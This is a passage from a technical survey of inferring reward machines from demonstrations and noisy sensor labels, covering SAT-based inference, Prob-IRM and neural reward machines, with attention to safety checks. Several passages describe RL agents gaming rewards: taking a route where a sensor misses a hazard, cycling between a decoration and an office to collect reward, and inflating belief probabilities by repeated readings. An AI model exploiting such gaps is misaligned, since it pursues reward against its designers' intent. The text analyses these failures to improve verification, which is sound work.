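All the learners above need rewards, or at least a record of which episodes succeeded. Often neither is recorded, as when a log of a skilled driver or a working robot shows only positions and actions at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains such demonstrations. Baert, Leroux and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, learned reward machines from visual demonstrations. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, describe such earlier work as limited to tasks with a single goal, where the machine mainly rewards partial progress. Their own method handles tasks with several stages, and they prove how much of the machine an observer can recover.

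### The same square, a different action

In a simple example, a robot works in a corridor of three squares, with coffee at one end, the office at the other and a hall between them. The robot starts in the hall and repeatedly carries coffee to the office, earning 1 for each delivery. At every step it moves towards the coffee or the office, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its reward machine has two states, $u_0$ (no coffee) and $u_1$ (carrying coffee). Each square has exactly one proposition, "coffee", "hall" or "office", so a label is a single name.

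An observer sees the squares, the labels and the robot's actions, but neither the rewards nor the machine state. The robot's policy depends on the machine state, so the observer has to describe it in some other way. Shehab and colleagues use the labels seen so far:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a sequence of labels, and $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the machine state after reading all of $\sigma$. The prefix tree policy $\pi_{\text{PTP}}$ gives the probability of each action for each environment state and each label history that can lead to that state.

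They assume that the expert maximises an entropy-regularised return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t))\big)\right],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices, and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much that counts. Such an expert prefers better actions but takes every action some of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best policy for the corridor behaves like this in the hall:

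| Labels so far | Moves towards the office |
| --- | --- |
| hall | 1.2% |
| hall, coffee, hall | 99.6% |
| hall, coffee, hall, office, hall | 1.2% |

The robot stands on the same square in all three rows, so only the machine state can explain the difference between 1.2% and 99.6%. The histories in the first two rows must therefore lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The matching behaviour in the first and third rows doesn't prove that those histories lead to the same machine state, because an expert can act identically in two different machine states.

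### Turning pairs into constraints

The SAT problem has the same transition variables $d_{u,\ell,u'}$ as joint inference from rewards. For each label, Shehab and colleagues arrange these variables in a matrix $B_\ell$ with one row for each machine state the label leads from and one column for each it leads to. Every row must contain exactly one 1, as determinism requires. If $e_1$ is the vector that marks the initial machine state, then

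$$v_\sigma = B_{\ell_k}^{\top} \cdots B_{\ell_2}^{\top} B_{\ell_1}^{\top} e_1$$

marks the machine state after the history $\sigma = \ell_1 \ell_2 \ldots \ell_k$. A negative example $\{\sigma, \sigma'\}$ adds the constraint that $v_\sigma$ and $v_{\sigma'}$ have no 1 in the same place. As before, the program looks for the smallest machine that fits.

For the many tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place, Shehab and colleagues add a "non-stuttering" constraint, which requires that if a label leads into a machine state, reading the same label again leaves the machine in that state. With two machine states, each label can then only leave both states unchanged, send both to $u_0$, or send both to $u_1$. The corridor's three labels therefore give $3^3 = 27$ candidate machines.

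A machine with one state can't satisfy any negative example, so the solver needs at least two states. The pair from the first two rows of the table then determines most of the machine. If "hall" sent both states to the same state, both histories would end there, so "hall" must leave the state unchanged. "Coffee" must then lead from $u_0$ to $u_1$, which leaves three candidates that differ in what "office" does. The second and third rows are also a negative example, and they require "office" to lead from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, which leaves only the correct machine.

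This machine still has no rewards. To find them, Shehab and colleagues pair its states with the environment states and solve an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem on the pairs. The rewards must depend only on the machine state and the label, and must make the observed policy optimal. This step requires the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption about entropy. Learning the machine's structure requires only an expert whose actions depend on the environment state and on the state of some reward machine.

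### How much history is enough

A machine that fits all histories of ten labels could still be wrong about the eleventh. Shehab and colleagues prove that the solver can stop at

$$l^* = |S|\, u_{\max}^2$$

labels, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ an upper bound on the number of machine states. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side in the environment. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of an environment state and two machine states, so a longer history must pass through some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. If the learned machine confuses two long histories after which the expert acts differently, it therefore also confuses two short ones, and the solver would already have rejected it.

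Someone who knows the prefix tree policy exactly to that depth can recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the best policy for each produces the same prefix tree policy there. No method could guarantee more from behaviour alone, since the prefix tree policy contains everything the observer can see. Histories that cannot occur in the environment do not affect whether two machines are policy-equivalent.

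The bound turned out to be very generous in small worlds where Shehab and colleagues computed the expert's policy exactly:

| Task | Environment states | Machine states allowed | Sufficient depth | Depth used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | true machine |
| The same, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | true machine |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | true machine |
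| Stack in two arrangements, avoiding a bad one | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | smaller machine |

The hallway world has fewer squares but needs longer histories, because the robot observes the label "hallway" between any two rooms. The solver took less than a second for the patrol. The non-stuttering constraint cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. This mattered mostly because writing that many constraints into the solver takes far longer than solving them.

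### The bad stack

The last task in the table matters most for safety. The robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, and the true reward machine has four states. If the robot builds the two required arrangements in order, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it builds the forbidden arrangement on the way, it receives 0.2 once and then 0 forever.

In both of these final states, the robot's actions no longer affect its rewards, so the expert acts completely at random. An observer cannot tell "finished" from "ruined" from what happens afterwards. The solver therefore merged the two into one machine state and returned a three-state machine. Allowing four machine states at the same depth did not restore the distinction, and the solver found more than a thousand solutions.

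The three-state machine is consistent with the expert's behavior, and it can still discourage the bad stack through the reward given when it happens. But it has only one final state, so it must give the same rewards after a bad stack as after a good one. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Shehab and colleagues used, one version of the machine could give the whole value of finishing, about 100, at once and no reward in the final state. A second version could give 1 per step in the final state and a penalty of 98.8 for entering it through the bad stack, for a discounted total of 0.2. If no step after a bad stack may earn a positive reward, the true machine and the first version meet the requirement, but the second violates it.

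### From exact probabilities to recordings

Real demonstrations give action counts, not exact probabilities, and two counts almost always differ a little. If every difference became a negative example, the solver would soon have no solution. Shehab and colleagues accept a pair only if the difference is unlikely to be chance. For history $j$, suppose the recordings contain $n_j$ visits to the environment state in question, and let $\epsilon$ be half the total difference between the two estimated distributions over actions. The chance that an estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

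$$\delta_j = (2^{|A|} - 2)\, e^{-n_j \epsilon^2 / 2},$$

where $|A|$ is here the number of actions, and they require $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le \alpha$ for a threshold $\alpha$ that the user sets. In the corridor, with two actions and a stark difference in behaviour, ten visits after each history are enough at $\alpha = 0.05$. With the nine actions of the block world and a total difference of 0.5, it takes about 320.

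Because some false pairs remain, Shehab and colleagues use a weighted MAX-SAT solver. It enforces the constraints that make the machine deterministic and complete, and satisfies as many of the negative examples as it can.

For the task with three arrangements, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 solutions, 5,000 left four, and a million left two, which are the same machine with its states renamed. For the task with the bad stack, 1,000 demonstrations left four solutions, and a million left the same four. Apart from the names of their states, these are only two machines. One is the three-state machine above. In the other, building the bad stack after the first arrangement changes nothing, so the robot can still go on to the second arrangement and finish. This is much the same error as in the reward machine for the coffee task that ignores decorations. To rule out this second machine,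 a demonstration would have to include the bad stack and then return to the first arrangement, which an expert acting at random seldom does.

Shehab and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm with two joints, which had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They trained the expert with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, divided the continuous positions and speeds into 17.4 million environment states, and recorded a million runs. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, depending on the threshold, and the plain SAT problem had no solution. MAX-SAT found two different machines. Only the same two remained when they used the true machine to remove the false examples by hand, so the remaining ambiguity comes from the data rather than the false examples, and a user without the true machine would have to pick one.

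The last experiment uses data from real mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let untrained mice explore a maze of tunnels overnight. Some of the mice were short of water, which was available at only one place deep inside the maze. Shehab and colleagues took 200 recorded paths from these thirsty mice, each 22 steps long, and labelled the maze's 127 locations as "water", "home" or neither. With two machine states allowed, the solver returned a single machine. It fits the behaviour other researchers have reported, in which the mice head for the water and, after drinking, explore or go home.

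The rewards explain much less. The mice left most of the maze unvisited in these recordings, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, so Shehab and colleagues raised the zeros to 0.05 before fitting. The policy produced by the fitted rewards is at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random. Adding a third machine state made the fit slightly worse. The two-stage structure seems believable, but checking those reward values would reveal little about mice.

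### Inferring the labels too

All these experiments relied on a supplied labelling function. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (April 2026), Shehab and colleagues drop this requirement too. They condition the policy on the sequence $\tau$ of environment states instead of the label history, and call the result a history policy, $\pi_h(a \mid s, \tau)$. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different paths, the labels along those paths must lead to different machine states, whatever the labels are.

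The solver now has to find the labels and the machine together. A second set of Boolean variables assigns propositions to environment states, again exactly one per state. Each environment state uses the transitions of its assigned proposition. The user need not know how many propositions there are, since one per environment state is always enough. The same argument about loops shows that a depth of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ is again sufficient.

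There are far more paths than label histories, though, because many paths share the same labels. In the patrol world of 16 squares, paths of up to nine steps produced 414 million negative examples, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues used a random sample of these examples and recovered the true machine and the true division of the squares into rooms. The propositions have arbitrary names, so a person still has to work out what each one means before writing a specification.

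Most of the long paths teach the solver nothing new. The active version of the method therefore starts from short paths, which leave many candidates, and then chooses what to ask:

1. It takes a sample of the candidate machines, each with its own labelling.
2. It searches for pairs of slightly longer paths to the same square on which the candidates disagree, some predicting that both paths lead to one machine state and others that they lead to two. An even split is best.
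3. It asks how the expert would act after each path in the best pairs, up to 250 pairs per round.
4. Wherever the expert's actions differ, it adds a negative example, which removes every candidate that predicted a single machine state. It then lengthens the paths by one step and repeats.

On the patrol task, the method began with 1,152 candidates from paths of up to six steps. With 200 candidates in each sample, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the true solution by length 13. Random questions still left 378 candidates on average.

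| | All paths | Chosen paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest path | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Paths stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Two thirds of the faster method's time went into solving the problem for the initial short paths.

The other task, in a warehouse of the same size, was to carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and back while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. The first round left over 150,000 candidates, and the program kept 10,000 of them. With 100 candidates in each sample, all 15 trials found the true machine by length 12, while random questions had achieved almost nothing by length 20. The solver gave the danger zone its own proposition, though no one had pointed the zone out.

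That result is encouraging for safety, but it depends on being able to find out how the expert would act after any path, including paths through the danger zone. The program computed the expert's exact action probabilities in these cases. With a human expert, researchers would have to put the person in each situation often enough to estimate the probabilities. Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool, since it assumes a discrete world and access to the expert's policy.

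### Equivalent machines with opposite verdicts

The safety check reads a machine's transitions and rewards, while demonstrations determine a machine only up to policy equivalence. The corridor shows how much can hide in that gap. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "decoration", because the same kind of robot will later work in other offices, but the corridor itself has no decorations. The specification is that after breaking a decoration, the robot earns nothing until it has fetched fresh coffee:

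$$\Box\big(\text{decoration} \to \neg(\neg \text{coffee}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{rewarded})\big).$$

The two negative examples still determine what "hall", "coffee" and "office" do. They don't constrain "decoration", so three two-state machines remain possible. We assume all three give a reward of 0 for the decoration itself.

| What a decoration does | Check on the machine alone | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
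| Sends the machine to $u_0$: the delivery is cancelled | passes | – |
| Changes nothing | fails | coffee, decoration, office |
| Sends the machine to $u_1$: it counts as coffee | fails | decoration, office |

All three machines are policy-equivalent in the corridor. They have the same number of states and give the same reward on every label sequence that can occur there, so an expert following any of them would produce the same demonstrations, however many the observer recorded. Returning any of them meets the learner's guarantee, so the solver's arbitrary choice determines the verdict of the specification check, as can also happen with machines learned from rewards.

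Checking the product of each machine and the corridor removes the disagreement, and all three machines pass. The model checker explores only what can happen on those three squares, where the label "decoration" never occurs. This is the right result for a robot that stays in the corridor, and it spares the engineer two false alarms. However, the pass is vacuous because the specification is about an event that cannot happen in the corridor.

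The difference shows up again when the machine is used in a new office. Suppose the direct route from the coffee to the office takes two steps but passes through a decoration, while the detour takes six. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery is worth 0.81 by the direct route and 0.53 by the detour. If decorations change nothing, the best policy is to walk straight through. If a decoration cancels the delivery, the robot takes the detour. If it counts as coffee, the robot can ignore the coffee and walk back and forth between the decoration and the office, collecting a reward each time it reaches the office.

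The product check has to be repeated for every new environment, and it needs a model of each one. It tests only the machine the solver returned, so the result in a new office doesn't show whether the original expert would have avoided decorations there. If the machine was inferred from raw trajectories, its labelling function covers only the states of the old environment, so somebody has to label the new building's squares before any check can start.

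If the machine will only supply a new robot's rewards, an engineer can choose one that passes, as with a specification built into the learner. Checking all the solutions would reveal more about what the expert was pursuing. Shehab and colleagues already list them by having the solver exclude each one it has found. A verdict that holds for every machine on the list doesn't depend on which one the solver happens to return, at least among machines of that size.

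### Rewards that behaviour cannot determine

Policy-equivalent machines can also get different verdicts on sequences that do occur, and the product check doesn't help in that case. The simplest example is adding 0.1 to every reward in the corridor. Every policy's discounted return rises by the same amount, $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, so the best policy stays the same. But the machine now gives a positive reward at every step, so any requirement of the form "no positive reward after a violation" fails if the violation can happen.

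More generally, one can pick any number $\Phi(u)$ for each machine state and replace the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$ on label $\ell$ with

$$\delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u).$$

Over an infinite run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(u_0)$ at the start, which is the same for every policy. With $\Phi(u_0) = 0$ and $\Phi(u_1) = 1$, the corridor machine gives a reward of 0.9 for fetching coffee, −0.1 for each further step carrying it, and 0 on delivery. The original machine satisfies "every positive reward comes at the office". The altered machine violates it the first time the robot reaches the coffee, although both machines lead to the same behaviour in this corridor and any other environment.

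These failures are harmless, unlike the ones about decorations, because the change gives the robot no new incentive. They mean that the sign of a reward inferred from demonstrations carries little information by itself. The containment check was designed for observed rewards, where a reward of 1 is a fact about the environment. For inferred rewards, the person running the check would have to either fix a convention first, such as preferring the solution with the fewest nonzero rewards, or check what the best policy does.

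### Asking about what cannot happen

The active method can't determine what a decoration does in the corridor because it queries only paths that the environment allows. A person could answer that question. Roy and Huang (2026) learn LTL formulas on finite traces this way in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program keeps every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far, constructs a trace on which two of these formulas differ, and shows that trace to a teacher, who says whether it is acceptable without having to read a formula.

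The program can use only traces that an environment can produce, or it can use any sequence of labels. In tests with a simulated teacher and 36 target formulas, it identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 2.5 further questions with feasible traces and 6.2 with unrestricted ones. With feasible traces, however, the program identifies the formula only relative to that environment, a limitation shared by policy equivalence. Nobody seems to have combined such questions with reward machines learned from demonstrations, but the corridor would need only two questions: whether "coffee, decoration, office" should earn a reward, and whether "decoration, office" should.

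## The finite vocabulary of propositions

A model checker compares a reward machine with a specification label by label, so it treats two moments with the same label as identical. Suppose a visitor sometimes stands in the OfficeWorld corridor, and the agent can knock the visitor over on its way to the office. None of the eight propositions concerns visitors, so the corridor gives the empty label whether the agent walks past the visitor or into them. Both runs produce the same trace, earn the same rewards from the machine and satisfy the same formulas. A specification in this vocabulary cannot include the rule "never hit a visitor", and no counterexample can show a collision. A machine can therefore pass every check that the vocabulary allows and still reward a run in which the agent hits the visitor.

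Learning sometimes reveals the gap. If the environment withholds the reward after a collision, the agent will eventually record two traces with identical labels but different rewards. No machine of any size can reproduce both, so an exact SAT learner finds no solution, and an engineer knows to look for a missing fact. But if the environment's reward ignores collisions, the traces are all consistent and don't reveal the gap. This case is more dangerous because the agent also has no incentive to avoid visitors.

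Even a reward that needs no memory depends on the vocabulary. Krug and Neider point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a reward machine cannot express a reward for one particular square until somebody adds a proposition for that square. The designer must either keep extending the labelling function as new tasks come up or try to cover every possible task from the start. Krug and Neider consider both impractical. They are writing about tasks, but a list of possible harms is probably at least as hard to complete.

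### The cost of more propositions

The number of possible labels, 256 in OfficeWorld, doubles with each new proposition, which adds work for the learner as well as the model checker. The SAT formula for joint inference has a transition variable for each combination of a label and an ordered pair of machine states. With three machine states, the formula has 2,304 of these variables for eight propositions and about 9.4 million for twenty.

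The learner also needs more data. A proposition for visitors raises the number of labels that the OfficeWorld map produces from nine to eighteen if a visitor can stand on any kind of square, and the traces have to cover each label in each machine state. Old traces may not help, because if they contain only labels, nobody can work out where the visitors were.

Like a model checker, a learner can group labels by conditions instead of listing them. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, does this for the reward machines described below. For each possible edge between two machine states, it considers two candidate rules per proposition, so going from eight propositions to twenty raises the number of candidates from 16 to 40. The conditions also determine how the machine handles labels that never occurred. For example, an edge that requires only "office" applies whether or not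 a visitor is present. Ignoring a proposition unless the data require it is a sensible default for "mail" but not for "visitor".

### When the labels are wrong

A proof about a reward machine applies to the labels the machine reads, which can be wrong. Suppose a model checker has shown that the machine never gives a reward after a decoration breaks, but the sensor misses 5% of decorations. In 20 independent encounters, the chance of at least one miss is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. After a miss, the machine is still in the state for an undamaged office and gives the full reward on delivery. To bring the chance below 1%, the sensor could miss only about one decoration in 2,000.

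The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and training can make that assumption false. If the sensor always misses one decoration behind a pillar, and the shortest route to the office crosses that decoration, the agent gets the most reward by taking that route every time. The 5% average then no longer describes the miss rate the agent encounters, because training has led it to a route where the sensor fails.

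False alarms cause a different problem, because most squares are empty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example with two coffee squares on a map of 108. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on coffee squares and elsewhere. If the agent visits every square once, it can expect 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false alarms, so only 65% of detections are correct. With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the figure would be 26%.

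### Learning the labels along with the machine

If the propositions belong to fixed places, the agent can correct its labels by looking repeatedly. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) combines this with joint inference. The agent stores the probability that each proposition holds in each square. At each step it receives sensor readings, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and treats a proposition as true wherever its probability is at least 0.5. When the probabilities have changed enough, the agent discards its traces and machine and starts again with the new labels.

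It has to start again because a single wrong label can make every machine wrong. A slightly changed version of their example shows why. On a grid of two rows and five columns, the coffee is in the second square of the top row and the office in the fourth square of the bottom row. The second and third squares of the bottom row are obstacles. The agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle, but the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in the fourth square of the top row:

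| Route from the coffee | Labels the agent records | Reward at the office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right, right, down | {coffee}, { }, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| right, down, right | {coffee}, { }, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

The first route passes only the imaginary obstacle and the second crosses a real one. Both routes have the same labels, so no reward machine can give them different rewards.

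Other mistakes leave the rewards consistent. If the task accepts either coffee or water, an agent whose sensor mistakes water for coffee still learns a machine that works. But checking that machine against a specification that treats the two drinks differently would give a wrong verdict, and no contradiction in the data would reveal the error.

The agent can learn from a poor sensor if it knows the sensor's error rates. Suppose the sensor reports an obstacle 60% of the time when there is one and 40% of the time when there isn't. Each positive reading multiplies the odds of an obstacle by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each negative reading divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the agent needs 12 more positive readings than negative ones to be 99% sure, which takes about 60 readings in total. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one, because the agent can reverse its readings.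 The agent learns nothing only if the sensor reports obstacles equally often whether or not there is one.

The experiments support this. In an office world of 108 squares, the agent needed a median of 776,000 steps to learn the task with a perfect sensor, and exactly as many with a sensor that was always wrong. On 75 floor plans of real houses, turned into grids, the task was to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With each of four sensor models, the agent found a reward machine on every plan and needed a median of 40,000 to 49,000 steps. When it started from random beliefs about the labels and never updated them, the median was 190,000. Verginis and colleagues had to leave 12 of the plans out of that comparison because the inference took too long. On a harder task, the agent never found a machine without updating its beliefs.

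The proof of convergence assumes that the labels are correct from some episode onwards, and it requires the same enormous episode length as the proof for joint inference. The simulated sensors also behaved exactly as the agent's model of them predicted. Verginis and colleagues leave two cases for later work: sensors that don't match the model, and propositions whose truth changes over time. A visitor who walks around is an example of the second case. Inferring machines with more than seven states also took unreasonably long.

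### Prob-IRM: learning from uncertain traces

Prob-IRM does not need the labels to become certain. Parac, Nodari and colleagues presented it in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* in 2024, with tests in gridworlds, and extended it to continuous worlds in October 2026. The sensors give each proposition a probability at each step, and the method turns these probabilities into examples for ILASP:

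1. For each recorded episode, it draws ten definite traces. If the probability of coffee at some step is 65%, six or seven of the ten will typically include coffee there.
2. It marks each trace by how the episode ended: in success, in a dead end or unfinished. Beginnings of finished traces also serve as unfinished examples. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain how an episode ended, for instance because a person watches.
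3. It gives each distinct trace a weight, which is larger the more often the trace was drawn and the rarer its kind of ending is.
4. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the length of its rules plus the weights of all the examples it gets wrong.

An exact SAT learner must reproduce every trace, including those with sensor errors. Prob-IRM can ignore a trace if fitting it would add more to the learning objective than the trace's weight.

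While acting, the agent tracks a probability for each machine state rather than a single current state. After the 65% coffee reading, it assigns about 65% to "coffee fetched" and 35% to "no coffee yet". The method also uses these probabilities to decide when to learn a new machine. At the end of each episode, it computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the machine had assigned to the actual ending. If this error has averaged more than 0.6 since the last revision, ILASP runs again. A machine that always gave the actual ending a probability of 55% would average about 0.6. Revisions must be a minimum number of episodes apart, and a new machine replaces the old one only if its total cost is lower.

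Parac and colleagues tested the extended version on randomly generated OfficeWorld maps and in WaterWorld, where the agent floats among moving coloured balls and has to touch them in a given order. They compared it with a correct handcrafted machine and with a recurrent network, which has no machine and must learn what to remember. The noise affected only the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find. They describe the noise by a "confidence", the probability that a detected proposition is really there.

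| Task | Confidence 1.0 | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee, then office | solved | solved | solved | fails |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solved | solved | solved | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | solved | solved | worse, because of one hard set of maps | fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | solved | solved | solved | much slower |
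| Red before green, blue at any time | solved | solved | solved | slower |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved | solved | solved | no progress |

On the tasks it solved, Prob-IRM did about as well as the handcrafted machine, though it often took longer because it first had to learn the machine. An earlier ILASP learner that treats every reading as correct solved the OfficeWorld tasks without noise but did much worse with noise.

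These noise levels are lower than they appear. With two coffee squares among 108, a detection reaches a confidence of 0.8 only if the sensor is correct about 99.5% of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about a detector that makes an error on one square in twenty.

In a more realistic test, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the OfficeWorld propositions, using data from 1,000 random episodes. They measured detection quality by the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is at best 1. The detector for decorations, the hazard in OfficeWorld, was the weakest, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.94 for coffee. Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine both produced mediocre policies, so the correct machine didn't help much with labels this poor.

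Longer tasks are also difficult. At a confidence of 0.8, the agents reliably visited up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. A sampled trace keeps every correct detection about half the time for three places and only a third of the time for five, even before counting false alarms. As tasks get longer, the learner therefore soon has too few clean examples of success.

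### What uncertain labels do to the check

The machine that works best with noisy sensors may not be the correct one. When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine can go straight to "done" if coffee and office appear in the same label. When both of those sensors are noisy, every step adds a small probability that this has happened, and over a long episode the agent may wrongly conclude that it has finished. The learned machine accumulates that probability more slowly. This helps the agent, but a machine adapted to its sensors represents what the environment rewards less accurately, and if it fails a check, the sensors may be the cause.

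Weighting also creates a safety risk, because a rare but genuine trace looks like a sensor error. In a small example from the same work, an agent has to visit either A or B. The examples weigh 10 in total, and each edge in the machine adds a penalty of 6. After one visit to each place, each example weighs 5, so ignoring one is penalized less than adding a second edge. As the visits continue, the learner alternates forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, even though the labels are perfect. In the main experiments the weights total 3,200, so the edge penalty is small by comparison, but the program still discards any example that weighs less than 2. If a sequence of events leads to a dead end only very rarely, the evidence for it could be discarded before it reaches the learner.

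Passing the containment check also guarantees less when labels are uncertain. The check shows that no definite label sequence with a violation earns a reward, but the agent now receives an average of the rewards from several machine states, weighted by their probabilities. In the version of the coffee task where breaking a decoration cancels all later rewards, suppose the agent breaks one but still gives a 30% probability to "coffee fetched, nothing broken". It then earns 0.3 for walking into the office, although the machine passes the check.

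The agent can even raise such probabilities without learning anything. If it stands on a square with a 65% coffee reading and keeps walking into the wall, it gets the same reading each time but treats it as new evidence, so its probability of having coffee rises to 88% and then to 96%. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments. A longer search for reward, or a task where the sensor for the final step has this weakness, might give a different result.

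### Symbols learned from rewards

Somebody still has to choose the propositions for all these methods. Four newer designs reduce that work. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains a network to recognise the symbols, and *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also learns the reward machine. *FORM* (2025) introduces first-order reward machines, whose conditions can refer to objects and their properties. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines test the numbers in the environment state directly. Language models can also propose propositions, and a software agent's tool calls can serve as ready-made ones.

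| Design | What the user still supplies | What researchers have tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural | the machine and its symbols; rewards for partial progress | small grids with five symbols, seen as coordinates or images |
| Fully learnable neural | the number of symbols and of machine states | the same kind of grid, with the true number of symbols |
| First-order | a labelling function for the objects | small discrete worlds |
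| Symbolic | the conditions, or templates for them and their number | discrete and continuous worlds |

The grids for the neural designs resemble the game Minecraft and contain a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The user supplies a machine for this, but the agent doesn't know what any of the objects looks like. A network turns each observation into a probability $p_i$ for each symbol $i$, including one for an empty square. If the row vector $q_t$ holds the probabilities of the machine states and $M_i$ is the transition matrix for symbol $i$, then

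$$q_t = \sum_i p_i \, q_{t-1} M_i.$$

The machine's rewards follow from $q_t$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between these rewards and the ones the agent received. The environment has to reward each step towards the goal, because if it gave a reward only at the end, a failed episode would contain no information about the symbols.

The agents did nearly as well as agents with the true labels, especially when they observed coordinates instead of images, and generally much better than recurrent networks. But a network can predict every reward correctly and still assign the wrong names. In the task with three objects in any order, the objects' names, which include "lava" and "pickaxe", can be permuted in six ways. The gem and the empty square, which never matter, can each take either of their two names. So 24 assignments fit every possible episode, and only one is correct.

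Umili and colleagues call the wrong assignments "reasoning shortcuts". With five symbols there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible assignments. An average of 27 fitted perfectly in tasks that only required visits, and 6 in tasks that also had something to avoid. These numbers are small, but one wrong name is enough to invalidate a check. If the network labels the pickaxe "lava", a model checker may correctly prove that the machine never gives a reward after "lava", but the proof will apply to the pickaxe instead of the lava.

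More training cannot solve this, because the network learns from rewards only the distinctions that affect them. The gem and the empty square remain interchangeable however long the agent explores. A separate safety specification is most useful for distinctions that matter to people but do not affect the reward, and such a network cannot learn these from rewards.

A user can at least find out in advance which names are uncertain. Umili and colleagues' program for listing the possible assignments needs only the reward machine as input and took less than a second per task on average. An engineer could rewrite the specification under each assignment and check every version. If all versions get the same verdict, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that specification. If the verdicts differ, someone has to label a few images of lava to resolve the ambiguity.

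In the fully learnable version, the symbols have no names. This version usually did better than recurrent networks, most clearly in tasks with something to avoid, and performed about the same with 5 or 30 machine states available. Dewidar and Umili describe the result as more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is compact. A safety check needs that, but it also needs symbols with known meanings. The machine might reward "symbol 3, then symbol 1", and nobody can write a requirement about symbol 3 before finding out what it stands for. The labels that Shehab and colleagues inferred from raw trajectories also lacked names, but each covered a definite set of squares that a person could look up. A network's symbol may respond to both lava and one particular patch of floor, in which case no ordinary word describes it.

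The learned transitions are also probabilities, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. Somebody would have to round them before using an ordinary model checker. The check would apply to the rounded machine, which may reward different sequences than the learned one.

### Conditions on objects and numbers

First-order reward machines use fewer symbols while keeping their meaning. With ten visitors, the requirement "nobody is in the robot's way" takes ten propositions, which alone allow 1,024 labels. A first-order condition can express the requirement once for all visitors. According to Krug and Neider, such machines often need fewer states, which speeds up learning. For a fixed number of visitors, a program can expand the condition into ordinary propositions for an ordinary model checker, but the result holds only for that number.

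Somebody still has to build the labelling function, including the detector that determines whether a visitor is in the way. Krug and Neider add that if a reward depends on a number being in some range, the user has to define the range beforehand, because the learner can't find its limits.

Their own symbolic reward machines do find such limits. A transition's condition might be $2 \le x < 3$, where $x$ is a variable of the environment state. In the simpler setting, the user supplies a list of complete conditions. In the other setting, the user supplies a template with blanks, such as a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and sets how many such conditions each machine state may have. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to problems such as linear arithmetic, then fills in the bounds, transitions and rewards together. The solver runs inside the same loop as in joint inference.

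The machine must never have two transitions available at once. With a fixed list of conditions, a program can work out in advance which ones overlap. With templates, the bounds are still unknown, so a constraint that no two boxes overlap would have to cover every possible environment state, which slows the solver badly. Krug and Neider avoid this by making each condition require the environment state to lie inside its own box and outside all the others.

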